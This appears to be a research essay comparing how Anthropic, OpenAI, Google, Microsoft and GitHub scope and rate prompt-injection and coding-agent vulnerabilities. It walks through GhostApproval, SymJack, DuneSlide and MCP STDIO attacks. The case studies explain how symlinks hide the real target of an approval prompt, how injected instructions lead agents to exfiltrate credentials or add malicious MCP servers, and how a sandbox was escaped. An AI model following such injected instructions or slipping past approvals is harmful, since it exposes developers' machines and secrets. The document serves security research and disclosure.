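GitHub does not pay for reports that only show untrusted text influencing the output of Copilot, its coding assistant. A prompt injection may qualify if it has a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from another repository or acting without a confirmation the product requires. GitHub sends reports about Copilot Chat in VS Code to Microsoft, which owns that feature. The same attack can therefore fall under GitHub's rules when Copilot runs in a terminal and under Microsoft's when it runs in VS Code.

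Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. The policy does not mention prompt injection. An injected instruction works through the model's response but can make Claude Code run a command, so a researcher could reasonably consider it either covered or excluded.

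Google's position on Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent that it released in November 2025, depends on the settings. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, security researcher Johann Rehberger described five weaknesses, including ways to steal data and run commands through prompt injection. He had reported similar flaws to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed, in May 2025. After researchers began reporting problems in Antigravity, Google published a list of known issues. The list included data theft and code execution through prompt injection, so reports of either could not earn a bounty, although Google was working on fixes (Willison, 2025).

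The list makes an exception if the attack works while automatic execution of terminal commands is off. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes Google's request to "please file a report" in that case. Google also treated the failure of another protection, Antigravity's Secure Mode, as a real flaw. CyberScoop reported that Pillar Security, an AI security firm, had found a prompt injection that ran code despite Secure Mode. Pillar reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty.

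Vendors also differ over malicious repositories, which are code projects that an attacker has prepared. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes cloning a repository, or copying it to one's own machine, as "an act of trust". GitHub holds users responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool. It still wants reports of attacks that bypass one of its security controls without requiring the user to trust malicious content.

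When users first open a project, Claude Code shows a dialog asking whether they trust it. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33068* describes how a repository's own settings file could make Claude Code skip this dialog. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* describes an earlier flaw that let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog. Anthropic fixed both flaws rather than treating users as responsible for everything that happened after they opened a malicious project.

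Anthropic holds users responsible for some settings. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, it can change a file that other software on the machine then runs. Under its bounty policy, Anthropic does not count that as a vulnerability. GitHub takes a similar view of changes a user reviews and accepts, but will consider a report if Copilot applied a change without the usual confirmation.

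For third-party tools, the rules depend on which company's software failed. Anthropic checks MCP servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit their security. GitHub's own MCP server acts with the user's credentials. GitHub accepts a report if the server returns data or performs an action that those credentials should not allow, but if text from the server misleads a model, GitHub treats it as ordinary prompt injection. OpenAI includes MCP in its safety programme and requires testers to follow the terms of any third party involved.

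The table compares these policies. "No specific rule" means the vendor's document does not address the topic specifically. A report on that topic may still qualify under a general rule.

| Vendor | Prompt injection | Malicious repositories | User approval | Third-party tools | Severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not named, but jailbreaks and model content are out of scope | Fixed as vulnerabilities when they bypassed the trust dialog | Bypassing the command prompt counts, but consequences of automatic edits do not | Users choose MCP servers, which Anthropic does not audit | No AI-specific scale |
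| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | In scope if it causes harm or a leak in at least half of attempts | No specific rule | No specific rule | MCP risks are in scope | No published scale |
| Google, Antigravity | Known issue without a bounty | Same rule as for other untrusted content | Google wants a report if commands run with automatic execution off | MCP calls needed no approval at launch | Google's AI rewards depend on the outcome and the product |
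| Microsoft | A vulnerability if it exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions for them | No specific rule | User interaction lowers the severity | No specific rule | Critical or Important, depending on interaction |
| GitHub | Eligible only with a concrete security impact | Cloning is the user's decision to trust | Accepted changes are the user's decision, but a missing confirmation may qualify | GitHub's MCP server must exceed the user's access | No AI-specific scale |

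Amazon, whose cloud division AWS also makes coding agents, gave only general guidance in the policy that Piao and colleagues studied. The policy described hallucinations and similar output as matters of "responsible AI usage" with "no clear application security impact". This does not show how Amazon would classify a flaw that let an agent leak a developer's files.

These rules can change while researchers are still testing a product. Between May and November 2026, GitHub added paragraphs to its list of ineligible submissions on changes that users approve, its MCP server and the limits of its coding agent. Anthropic judges a report under the policy in force when the finder disclosed the flaw, so later changes should not affect the report.

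### Scope by technique and scope by outcome

Some policies define scope by technique, or how an attack works, such as a rule that excludes all jailbreaks. Others define it by outcome, such as whether the attacker obtained private data. An attack can therefore use an excluded technique and still produce an outcome that the vendor wants reported.

Vendors seem to agree more readily about outcomes than about attack techniques. Piao and colleagues found that flaws described by the security goal at stake, such as protecting data or enforcing permissions, were in scope in 29 of 32 policy mentions, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection and 3 of 11 for jailbreaking. They note that a leak of sensitive data deserves a fix whether the attacker used prompt injection or SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query.

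Under an earlier version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks that affected only the user's own session. These cases are easier to tell apart by who is harmed than by whether the attack is called an "injection."

Excluding a technique does save vendors work. If a vendor already knows that its model sometimes follows instructions in files, another demonstration adds little. GitHub says that it has seen a sharp rise in reports without real security impact, partly because AI has made security research easier, and that some companies have closed their bounty programmes. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of what the attacker achieves.

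The drawback is that staff may reject a serious report because they recognise the technique. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how a researcher known as Wunderwuzzi used prompt injection to make Claude read private data and upload it to his own Anthropic account, up to 30 MB per file. Anthropic first classified his report as a "model safety issue", but later acknowledged that reports of such data theft are in scope.

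The first label could also have affected whether the public heard about the flaw. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which handles jailbreaks, must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot reveal even a resolved flaw outside the programme without permission. But Anthropic's ordinary bounty policy supports publication once the finder and the company have agreed on the timing.

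Outcome rules can set the standard of proof too high. OpenAI's 50% threshold helps its staff reproduce an attack, but an attacker doesn't need that success rate. A malicious comment that reached a thousand developers and worked on one in ten would affect about a hundred of them, yet OpenAI's rule would exclude it.

Google's exception for Antigravity and GitHub's rule on missing confirmations both depend on whether a protection failed. Two reports may describe the same attacker text and the same stolen file, but only one qualifies if only one user had switched on a control that should have stopped the attack. Staff can check this more easily than whether the model behaved reasonably. These rules give little help to users who keep weak default settings, such as Antigravity's default at launch, which let the model decide which commands were safe to run.

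### How vendors rate severity

Two vendors may count the same outcome as a vulnerability but disagree about how serious it is. In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), Microsoft announced a severity classification for AI flaws. Its current scale rates a prompt injection as Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action by the victim. The rating is Important if the victim must click at least once. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is.

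Microsoft assesses harmful or false content separately, as either in or out of scope, and gives it no severity rating. It does not consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability, so only some of the leaks that Li and Gao demonstrated would count as security flaws under its policy.

A flaw with a lower rating can still earn a bounty. Under December 2024 rules for its Copilot assistant, a different product from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft paid for both Critical and Important flaws. User involvement therefore counts less against a report under Microsoft's scale than under GitHub's rules, where a user's decision to accept a change can make the report ineligible. However, the two companies are not always describing the same act, and clicking a link is a weaker sign of consent than reviewing and approving a change.

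Google shows how severe it considers a flaw mainly by how much it pays for it. According to SecurityWeek, the AI reward programme that Google launched in October 2025 pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its most important products, and up to $15,000 in standard ones. Stealing sensitive data from either group of products earns up to $15,000. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of Google's examples, an injected prompt that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

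Some researchers want a scale that works across companies. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, hosts the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* project, which starts with measures used in CVSS and adds others for risks specific to AI. As in CVSS version 3, the value for user interaction is 0.85 if an attack needs no action by the user and 0.62 if it does.

Using the same formula would not remove the disagreement, because assessors would still have to choose the inputs. A coding agent acts only after a developer gives it a task, so one assessor might count every attack on it as requiring user interaction. Another might count only attacks that need a further step from the user, such as approving the harmful command. Similar choices produced the two different CVSS scores for the WeKnora flaw.

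Vendors also differ in how they treat behaviour that works as designed. Microsoft rates a Windows vulnerability as more severe if an attacker can combine it with designed behaviour to do more damage. A vendor could apply the same reasoning to coding agents. Running shell commands is a normal feature, but it makes a small error in the approval check much more dangerous.

### One report under five policies

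Suppose a developer clones a public library and asks a coding agent to explain one of its files. The agent follows an instruction in one of the file's comments and sends the developer's saved passwords to an attacker. The developer had earlier allowed the agent to run commands without asking. A researcher reports that the attack worked in six out of ten attempts. Suppose each of the five vendors receives this report about its own agent.

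OpenAI's rule for third-party prompt injection would cover this attack, because it leaked sensitive data and worked more than half the time. With four successes instead of six, it would not qualify. Microsoft's scale would also cover it, because the attacker obtained another user's data. Microsoft would rate it Critical or Important, depending on whether its staff counted the request to explain the file as user interaction.

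GitHub would probably reject the report because the developer chose to clone the library and show it to the agent, and the agent did not skip any confirmation its settings required. The finder could reply that stolen passwords are a concrete impact and that GitHub's list gives only examples of what qualifies. Google would treat the attack as a known issue and pay nothing, at least under the Antigravity list as Willison and ndevtk described it.

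Anthropic's answer is the hardest to predict because it accepted data theft as in scope in Wunderwuzzi's case, but also tells users that Claude Code has only the permissions they grant. The policy's exception for automatic file edits does not apply here, because the agent sent a file instead of editing one.

Now suppose the developer had required approval for every command, and the agent sent the passwords without asking. GitHub could accept the report because a required confirmation was missing, and Google's exception would apply because automatic execution was off. Anthropic welcomes reports of commands that bypass its permission prompt, but in May 2026 it warned that it was working on a broader fix and would probably close many of these reports as duplicates, so a valid report might earn no bounty. OpenAI and Microsoft would have accepted even the original report, because their rules are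 based on the theft of the passwords.

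## Does a user's approval make the result the user's responsibility?

Several vendors accept that a protection has failed when a coding agent skips a confirmation its settings require. They disagree about cases in which the user approved a prompt that left out what the action would really do. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes this problem in six coding agents, including Google's code editor Antigravity. Wiz is a cloud security company owned by Google.

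### How a harmless file name hides the real target

An attacker publishes a repository in which a file called project_settings.json is a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere on a developer's machine, such as the list of keys accepted for login. In the README, the attacker instructs readers to add text to the settings file. The developer clones the repository and asks the agent to set it up. The agent proposes the edit and the developer approves it. The operating system then follows the link and changes the sensitive file, which can give the attacker control of the machine.

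Wiz identifies two weaknesses. The first is CWE-61, in which the host writes to a path without checking where a symbolic link in it leads. Attackers have exploited this mistake since the early days of Unix. The second is CWE-451, which covers user interfaces that misrepresent critical information. Claude Code's prompt showed "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" without naming the real target.

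A vendor can fix either weakness without fixing the other. A host that refuses every write outside the project folder stops this attack even if its prompts are still misleading. If the host instead shows the real target, it may still follow the link, but the developer can see where the link leads and reject the write.

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the file as a link to a settings file before the prompt appeared. Wiz also attributes the same quoted sentence about a shell configuration file to both Claude Code and Augment, so one of those attributions may be a mistake. In both products, though, the model's output contained a warning that the user needed.

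### How the six vendors responded

Wiz reported the flaw to the vendors between 12 February and 5 March 2026. The agents did not all fail in the same way, as the table shows.

| Product | Reported | What the user saw | Vendor's response | Fix and CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | An undo button after the write | Accepted | Fixed 27 May, CVE-2026-12958 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 14 February | A prompt naming only the link | Rejected on 15 February and closed as Informative | No CVE, but later versions warn users |
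| Augment | 12 and 14 February | No prompt | Acknowledged, then called expected behaviour | No patch planned |
| Cursor | 27 February | A proposed edit naming only the link | Accepted | Fixed in version 3.0, CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | A prompt naming only the link | Accepted | Fixed 22 May, CVE pending in July |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | 2 March | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged on 23 June | No known fix |

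Wiz dates Cursor's fix to 5 June, when Cursor published the CVE. But version 3.0 had been available since 2 April, according to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), an account of two other reports to Cursor.

Augment and Windsurf both had the status "In Progress" when Wiz published. *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, by the security consultant clinesec, cites a later statement to the trade publication SC Media in which Augment said it had reproduced the findings but regarded the behaviour as expected and would not issue a patch. Windsurf had still not shipped a fix and did not answer press enquiries.

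Three of the six vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, though Wiz calls this "the majority of vendors". One of the three was Amazon, whose agent had written the file before the user could approve anything, so its fix is weak evidence about whether a misleading prompt is a vulnerability. Only the other two, Cursor and Google, fixed products that had asked for approval first.

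### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic replied to Wiz that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". Its reasoning has three premises:

1. The user confirmed that they trusted the folder before the session began.
2. The user then approved the edit in a permission prompt.
3. A user who has done both is responsible for the result, even if the folder contains a malicious link.

Anthropic's reply states the first two. The third is implicit, and most of the disagreement is about it.

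Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder, and the answer applies to the whole session. Anthropic treats this prompt as a security boundary. Besides the two CVEs for flaws that bypassed it, Anthropic called a similar fault "a security issue" in its release notes for version 2.1.51, because some commands in a project's settings could run before the user had accepted the prompt.

A good reason to give this answer a lot of weight is that a developer who trusts a malicious project will probably build it or run its tests. Either step can run the attacker's code with the developer's permissions, so the attacker gains little from also using a symbolic link.

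However, the sensitive file in GhostApproval is outside the folder the user trusted. Agreeing to work in a folder does not obviously mean agreeing to let its contents change the rest of the machine. And some developers ask an agent about a project because they have not yet decided whether to run it.

The user also gives this trust once, while the folder keeps changing. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, describes a similar report from November 2026 about Claude Code's extension for VS Code. The researcher behind the report gave the example of an attacker who takes over a colleague's account and adds a symbolic link to a shared repository. Everyone else receives the link the next time they synchronise.

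Anthropic also does not always treat a user's trust in a folder as the end of its own responsibility. It accepted a flaw that let a malicious repository use symbolic links to overwrite files in the user's home directory, and fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.163. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) says that the attack required the user to clone the repository and run Claude Code on it, which would normally include accepting the trust prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic also stopped Claude Code from reading its auto mode rules from a settings file inside the project.

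The user approved a prompt about project_settings.json. Whether that approval covers another file depends on what the prompt is for. In the VS Code case, the extension showed a path that appeared to be inside the project, although the file would be created elsewhere. According to the researcher, Anthropic replied that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details in it were not part of the security control. Anthropic closed the report as Informative.

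This reply makes Anthropic's position easier to apply but harder to defend. If the file name is not part of the control, the user has approved only that some edit may happen, which is a much weaker reason to hold them responsible for this particular edit.

### The informed consent argument

The opposing argument is that approval makes a user responsible only for what they could reasonably understand they were approving. In *SymJack* (2026), Adversa AI, a security company that reported a related attack, says the prompt must describe the action's real effect correctly and tell the user enough to decide whether to allow it. If the prompt names a harmless file while the host writes to a sensitive one, the description is wrong, and even a careful user would be misled.

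This argument has some support in the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which includes breaches of an "implicit security policy". A prompt that asks about one file implies that the host will change only that file. The researcher in the VS Code case made a similar point by asking why Claude Code requests approval for access through symbolic links if trusting the folder means trusting every link in it.

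Anthropic's handling of deny rules also supports the consent argument. Users can write these rules to forbid Claude Code from opening particular files. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes a flaw that let Claude Code reach a forbidden file through a symbolic link. Anthropic fixed it, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes a similar flaw that appeared later. In both cases Anthropic accepted that a rule about a file should apply to the file itself, whatever name the agent used to reach it. By the same logic, approval to edit project_settings.json should not cover a different file that the name links to.

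One objection is that no prompt can show every consequence of an action. An edit to a build script may be malicious even if the prompt shows the right file and every changed line. If a vendor had to guarantee that users fully understood what they approved, every harmful edit that a user approved would count as a vulnerability.

But the consent argument only requires the host to get the destination of a write right, which the prompt appears to state and the host can look up before it asks for approval. Judging whether the new contents are wise can reasonably be left to the user.

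A vendor could also argue that users can check for themselves. The researcher in the VS Code case recommends a standard terminal command that shows where a path really leads. This helps users who already suspect a link, but a prompt that looks normal gives others no reason to run the command. In some permission modes, the extension can also rename files in the project without asking, so a developer who knows that one name is a link may not recognise it under another.

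### SymJack and the approval of shell commands

Adversa AI published an attack called SymJack on 26 May 2026. A malicious repository contains instructions for the agent to copy what looks like a video file into a documentation folder. The destination is a symbolic link to the agent's configuration, and the "video" contains new settings. The next time the developer starts the agent, it launches a program the attacker chose.

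The agent makes the copy with a shell command instead of its editing tools. Adversa AI found that the editing tools checked for sensitive files, while the approval prompt for a shell command showed only the command's text. The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI, xAI's Grok Build and Google's command-line agents.

Three vendors gave answers based on the user's choices:

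- **Anthropic** closed the report as out of scope. It cited the trust prompt and an exclusion in its bounty programme for symbolic links that bypass permission prompts.
- **Google** said that the victim had to clone a malicious repository and approve a command, which it regarded as users attacking themselves.
- **OpenAI** closed the report as a false positive and pointed out that the user approves the copy.

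Cursor rejected the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about symbolic links, so it did not dispute the flaw. xAI and GitHub had not replied when Adversa AI last updated its post on 27 May.

Anthropic's exclusion can be read in two ways. Adversa AI took it to cover shortcuts that developers set up for themselves, not links that an attacker puts in a repository, but accepted that both readings were defensible. The researcher in the VS Code case later said that the programme's public guidelines contained no such exclusion.

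Google gave this answer even though it had fixed GhostApproval in the Antigravity editor four days before SymJack appeared. The two decisions may still be compatible. When the editor asks about a file, it shows the vendor's description of the action, which can be wrong. An agent that displays a shell command shows the user exactly what will run, even though the command's effect is hidden, so CWE-451 is a less natural fit.

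SymJack also fits Anthropic's trust argument better than GhostApproval does. In most of Adversa AI's tests, the configuration file was inside the project folder, so the write stayed within the area the user had trusted. But the new settings then started a program with all of the developer's permissions, so the effects extended beyond that area.

Hosts cannot predict what every shell command will do, since a command may start a script that does almost anything. But they can check where a simple copy command will write, and Claude Code began doing some of this checking soon after Anthropic rejected the report.

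### Which version of Claude Code changed what?

On 7 July 2026, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic told Wiz that it had already dealt with the problem. Version 2.1.32 had added a symlink warning to the edit and write prompt on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. Anthropic said it had added the warning after an internal review. Its earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

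This is hard to reconcile with the report, because Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The table compares these claims with the release notes. The notes for 2.1.129 come from *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.129*. The entries for the last two versions rely on summaries in Ishikawa's (2026) *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* and Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.173*.

| Version | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or researchers reported | What the release notes list |
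|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.32 | 5 February | Anthropic says the symlink warning shipped | No symlink warning |
| 2.1.42 | 13 February | Wiz saw a prompt that named only the link | No change to prompts |
| 2.1.49 | 19 February | Nothing | Prompts about restricted paths now give the reason |
| 2.1.129 | May | Adversa AI saw new warnings for some files | No symlink warning |
| 2.1.160 | June | Nothing | Confirmation before writes to shell startup files |
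| 2.1.173 | 11 June | Wiz says this and later versions resolve links and warn users | Small wording changes |

The release notes therefore do not confirm Anthropic's date, but they do not disprove it either, because they also omit the change that Adversa AI observed in version 2.1.129. According to the entry for 2.1.49, some prompts about restricted paths had previously appeared "with no context". Claude Code may already have detected links like Wiz's in early February without telling the user why it was asking. That would fit both accounts, though it is only an inference from one line.

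In its first reply, on 15 February, Anthropic argued that the user's approval was enough. The simplest answer would have been that the product showed the real target, so the reply makes it less likely that a clear warning was already working in Wiz's case.

The warning probably predates version 2.1.173, in which Wiz noticed it, since that version's notes list nothing relevant. The change in 2.1.129 was also narrower than Adversa AI implied when it wrote in its summary that Claude Code now shows where a write will really land. In Adversa AI's own comparison, the warning for one project configuration file still named the link. For a private login key, the real location appeared only in the prompt's second option, which offered to allow access permanently, so a user who chose the ordinary "yes" could easily miss it.

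By November, the terminal version resolved links before asking and warned about those that led outside the trusted folder. The VS Code extension still did not, according to the researcher, who tested version 2.1.322. The extension has more than 30 million installations.

**CVE-2026-39861 is a different flaw from GhostApproval**, though both involve Claude Code and symbolic links. According to the official description, reproduced in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-39861*, a command running inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a link to a location outside the project. Another part of Claude Code, which ran outside the sandbox, could then follow that link and write to the target without asking the user. In GhostApproval, the link arrives with the repository and Claude Code does ask the user.

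The other records also suggest that CVE-2026-39861 does not cover the misleading prompt. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), lists CWE-61 and a general weakness in handling file paths, but not CWE-451. Wiz's database entry, also titled *CVE-2026-39861*, credits a different researcher, and Wiz's GhostApproval report gives no CVE for Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the CVE-2026-39861 flaw in version 2.1.64, while the misleading prompt has no CVE.

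### Would the argument work if the prompt were different?

**The prompt shows the true path.** Anthropic's argument is strongest in this case. If the prompt says that the edit will change the list of login keys outside the project, a user who approves it has made the decision the prompt is meant to obtain. The user may still be tired or in a hurry, but the vendor has not misled them. However, the true path must appear where the user makes the choice, and for the private key in Adversa AI's test it did not. Wiz also recommends making a write outside the project look very different from an ordinary edit.

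In Windsurf and Amazon Q, the agent had already changed the file when the "accept" and "reject" buttons appeared. Clicking "accept" therefore could not have authorised the change, so the second premise is false. Rejecting the edit may also come too late, because an attacker can use a new login key as soon as it is in the file. The vendor's only remaining argument is that the user trusted the folder.

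Augment read and wrote files through links without asking the user for approval. In one of Wiz's tests, it opened a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and displayed the contents in the chat. The vendor could defend this as expected behaviour if it had told users that the agent may access any file on the machine. Otherwise, users would reasonably expect an agent working on one project to stay inside it. In a separate case involving a file called git.exe, Cursor also did not ask for approval.

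Anthropic treats a missing prompt as a fault, as in CVE-2026-39861. After version 2.1.68, it also released a fix for links that let Claude Code write outside the project when set to accept edits automatically. The user had agreed to automatic edits only within the project.

**The user has turned prompts off.** Anthropic says Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions option now removes the prompts even for shell configuration files and other protected paths, although the most destructive deletion commands still need approval. Someone who chooses this option has accepted the risk in advance, and its name makes the danger clear.

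Responsibility is less clear on the automated servers that build and test code. Adversa AI notes that these commonly trust their folders and approve tool calls automatically, because nobody is there to answer prompts. SymJack can then work without any clicks, through a code change proposed by a stranger. Whoever set up the server chose to remove the prompts, but nobody decided to trust that change.

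### DuneSlide: no approval and no malicious repository

In one case involving Cursor, the user had neither approved a harmful action nor opened a malicious project. Itay Ravia's team at the security company Cato Networks reported the two flaws involved, together called DuneSlide, on 19 February 2026. Version 2 of Cursor ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default, without asking for approval. The sandbox was supposed to stop those commands from changing files outside the project.

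The first flaw, CVE-2026-50548, involved the setting for a command's working folder. The model could choose that folder, and Cursor automatically allowed writes to it, even if it was outside the project. The second, CVE-2026-50549, involved symbolic links. Cursor normally checked where a link led, but if the check failed, it treated the file as inside the project. An attacker could make the check fail. With either flaw, an attacker could replace the program that enforced the sandbox, so later commands would run without restrictions.

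The attacker's instructions could come from a web page or through an ordinary MCP server, such as the one for Linear. The user only had to make a normal request that caused the agent to read them.

Cursor rejected both reports on 23 February. According to Ravia, it said its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers, even when the server was legitimate. Three days later, his team took the reports directly to Cursor's security staff, who reopened them. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0. On 5 June, it published the CVEs, each with a CVSS score of 9.8.

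The first decision focused on how the attacker's text reached the model, but the sandbox errors did not depend on that. *CVE-2026-50548*, the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes the first flaw without mentioning MCP. A sandbox is meant to limit the damage when an agent runs a harmful command, so an exclusion for one source of such commands is a poor reason to dismiss a sandbox failure.

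Wiz uses the same identifier, CVE-2026-50549, for GhostApproval in Cursor. The CVE therefore covers both an attack in which the user accepted a misleading edit and one in which Cursor did not ask for approval. It shows that Cursor accepted responsibility for following links out of the project, but not that Cursor considers a misleading prompt a vulnerability in itself.

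## Who is responsible for a flaw in a shared protocol?

Cursor wrote the sandbox that DuneSlide broke, so Cursor clearly had to repair it. Responsibility is harder to assign when many products rely on the same protocol. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that a design choice in MCP had exposed many products to attack. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the behaviour was expected, leaving product makers to decide whether to change their own code.

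### How a configuration file starts a program

A host can connect to an MCP server over a network or through STDIO, short for standard input and output. With STDIO, the server runs on the same machine as the host, and the host starts it:

1. The host reads a command and its arguments from a configuration file, such as "python" and the name of a script.
2. It passes them to one of the MCP SDKs, which has the operating system run the command.
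3. The SDK exchanges opening messages with the new program to establish that it is an MCP server.
4. If the program answers correctly, the host can use its tools. Otherwise the SDK returns an error.

The SDK detects that a program is not an MCP server only after the program has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports this behaviour in the official SDKs for every programming language.

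The danger depends on who chose the command in step 1, before any STDIO connection existed. If an application's developer fixed that command in the code, an outsider cannot change it. The danger arises when the command comes from someone who should not be able to run programs on that machine. Some accounts of the research wrongly place the weakness in the connection itself. For example, Dumbris (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior'* that any process able to write to the STDIO connection can inject commands.

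### Four ways for an outsider to choose the command

The researchers filed more than 30 reports between November 2025 and April 2026. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the attacks into four families:

- Some web applications let visitors or ordinary users add an MCP server and type in its command. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who asked, so an attacker did not need an account.
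- Flowise and Upsonic accepted only certain programs, such as npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. The researchers got past this filter by putting their own command in the arguments of a permitted program.
- In coding agents, prompt injection could lead the agent to add a malicious server to its own configuration file.
- Letta and DocsGPT showed users only network connections, but their servers still accepted a STDIO command if someone edited the request.

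OX Security's announcement, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, gives a different fourth family, malicious servers in public registries. Nine of the 11 registries the researchers tried accepted their test server. Those registries failed to review submissions, which has little to do with how the SDK starts a server. Anyone who installs a malicious server will run its code even if the launch command is ordinary.

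### How many systems were exposed?

The announcement's three headline figures are 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Only the server figure is close to a count of exposed systems.

The security blog flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* breaks down the downloads: 73 million for the Python SDK; 57 million for LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models; and 22 million for FastMCP, a library for building MCP software. These total 152 million, but one installation can count twice because LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the SDK, and automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Many installations will run only commands that a developer has fixed in advance.

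OX Security used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 7,374 servers and 915 reachable copies of LangFlow. Shodan can show that a server is reachable and which software it seems to run, which is weaker evidence than a successful attack. The researchers did run commands on six live platforms. Neither the announcement nor the advisory explains how the company got from about 7,000 servers to 200,000, the number in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

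### What the CVE records confirm

The announcement lists ten products but only nine CVE numbers, because it gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz. The later advisory corrects this, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) confirms that the number in its title belongs to Jaaz. The advisory also adds LangBot and Flowise, bringing the total to twelve products.

| Product | CVE | Confirmed by an official record or a copy | Outcome |
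|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Yes | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Yes | Fixed in version 0.16.0 |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Yes | Warning added in version 0.72.0 |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Yes | No fixed version listed |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Yes | No known fix |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Yes | No known fix |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Yes | No known fix |
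| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Yes | Versions up to 4.10.7 affected |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Not confirmed | Fixed, according to the researchers |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Not confirmed | No known fix |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Not confirmed | No known fix |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Not confirmed | Unclear |

The DocsGPT and Upsonic outcomes come from MITRE's *CVE-2026-26015* and NVD's *CVE-2026-30625 Detail*. GCVE's *CVE-2026-30624* (2026) and Tenable's *CVE-2026-30617* reproduce the official descriptions for Agent Zero and Langchain-Chatchat.

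OX Security rated the Jaaz and Windsurf flaws Critical, but their public CVSS scores put them one level lower, at High. Jaaz has a score of 7.3, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) gives Windsurf 8.0.

The official records describe the flaws as faults in the applications. NVD's *CVE-2026-54449 Detail* describes LangBot as letting any logged-in user set a STDIO command "without an adequate authorization boundary". LiteLLM has a second, overlapping CVE for two functions that let users test an MCP server before saving it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, these functions checked that a user had a valid key but not whether the user's role should allow them to run commands. On 8 June 2026, CISA added this flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

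By contrast, LiteLLM's founders blamed the SDK in the title of their notice. Dholakia and Jaffer's (2026) *Security Update* calls the flaw "Command Injection via Anthropic's MCP SDK", but all the changes it describes are to LiteLLM.

The LiteLLM record that the researchers had requested, MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), was of little use to scanners at first. It became public on 15 July, three months after the disclosure, and it lists version 1.18.10. The overlapping flaw first appeared in version 1.74.2, so 1.18.10 may be a typing error.

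### Why Windsurf was the only coding agent with a CVE

In Windsurf, text from an attacker's website could lead the agent to add a malicious server to its MCP configuration, and the server's command then ran. OX Security calls this a zero-click attack, but its account begins with the victim copying a prompt from the attacker's site. NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026) more precisely describes commands that run "without further user interaction".

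MITRE assigned this CVE, so its existence does not mean that Cognition, the maker of Windsurf, agreed with the finding. The researchers list the flaw as "Reported" and do not mention a reply from the company.

They found the same route in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. These agents asked the user at least once before changing the configuration file, and their makers did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. OX Security points out that a user may allow the change without knowing what it contains. GhostApproval raised the same dispute about informed consent, but here the approved edit determines which program the host starts.

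The replies that flyingpenguin collected from the company's full report are short:

- Anthropic, which the researchers contacted on 7 January 2026, called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design "a secure default".
- Google treated it as a known issue in Gemini CLI, with no CVE and no fix planned soon.
- Cursor said it was by design, because the user must accept the edit to the configuration file.
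- LangChain, which makes an adapter for using MCP servers, said application authors must check input from untrusted sources.
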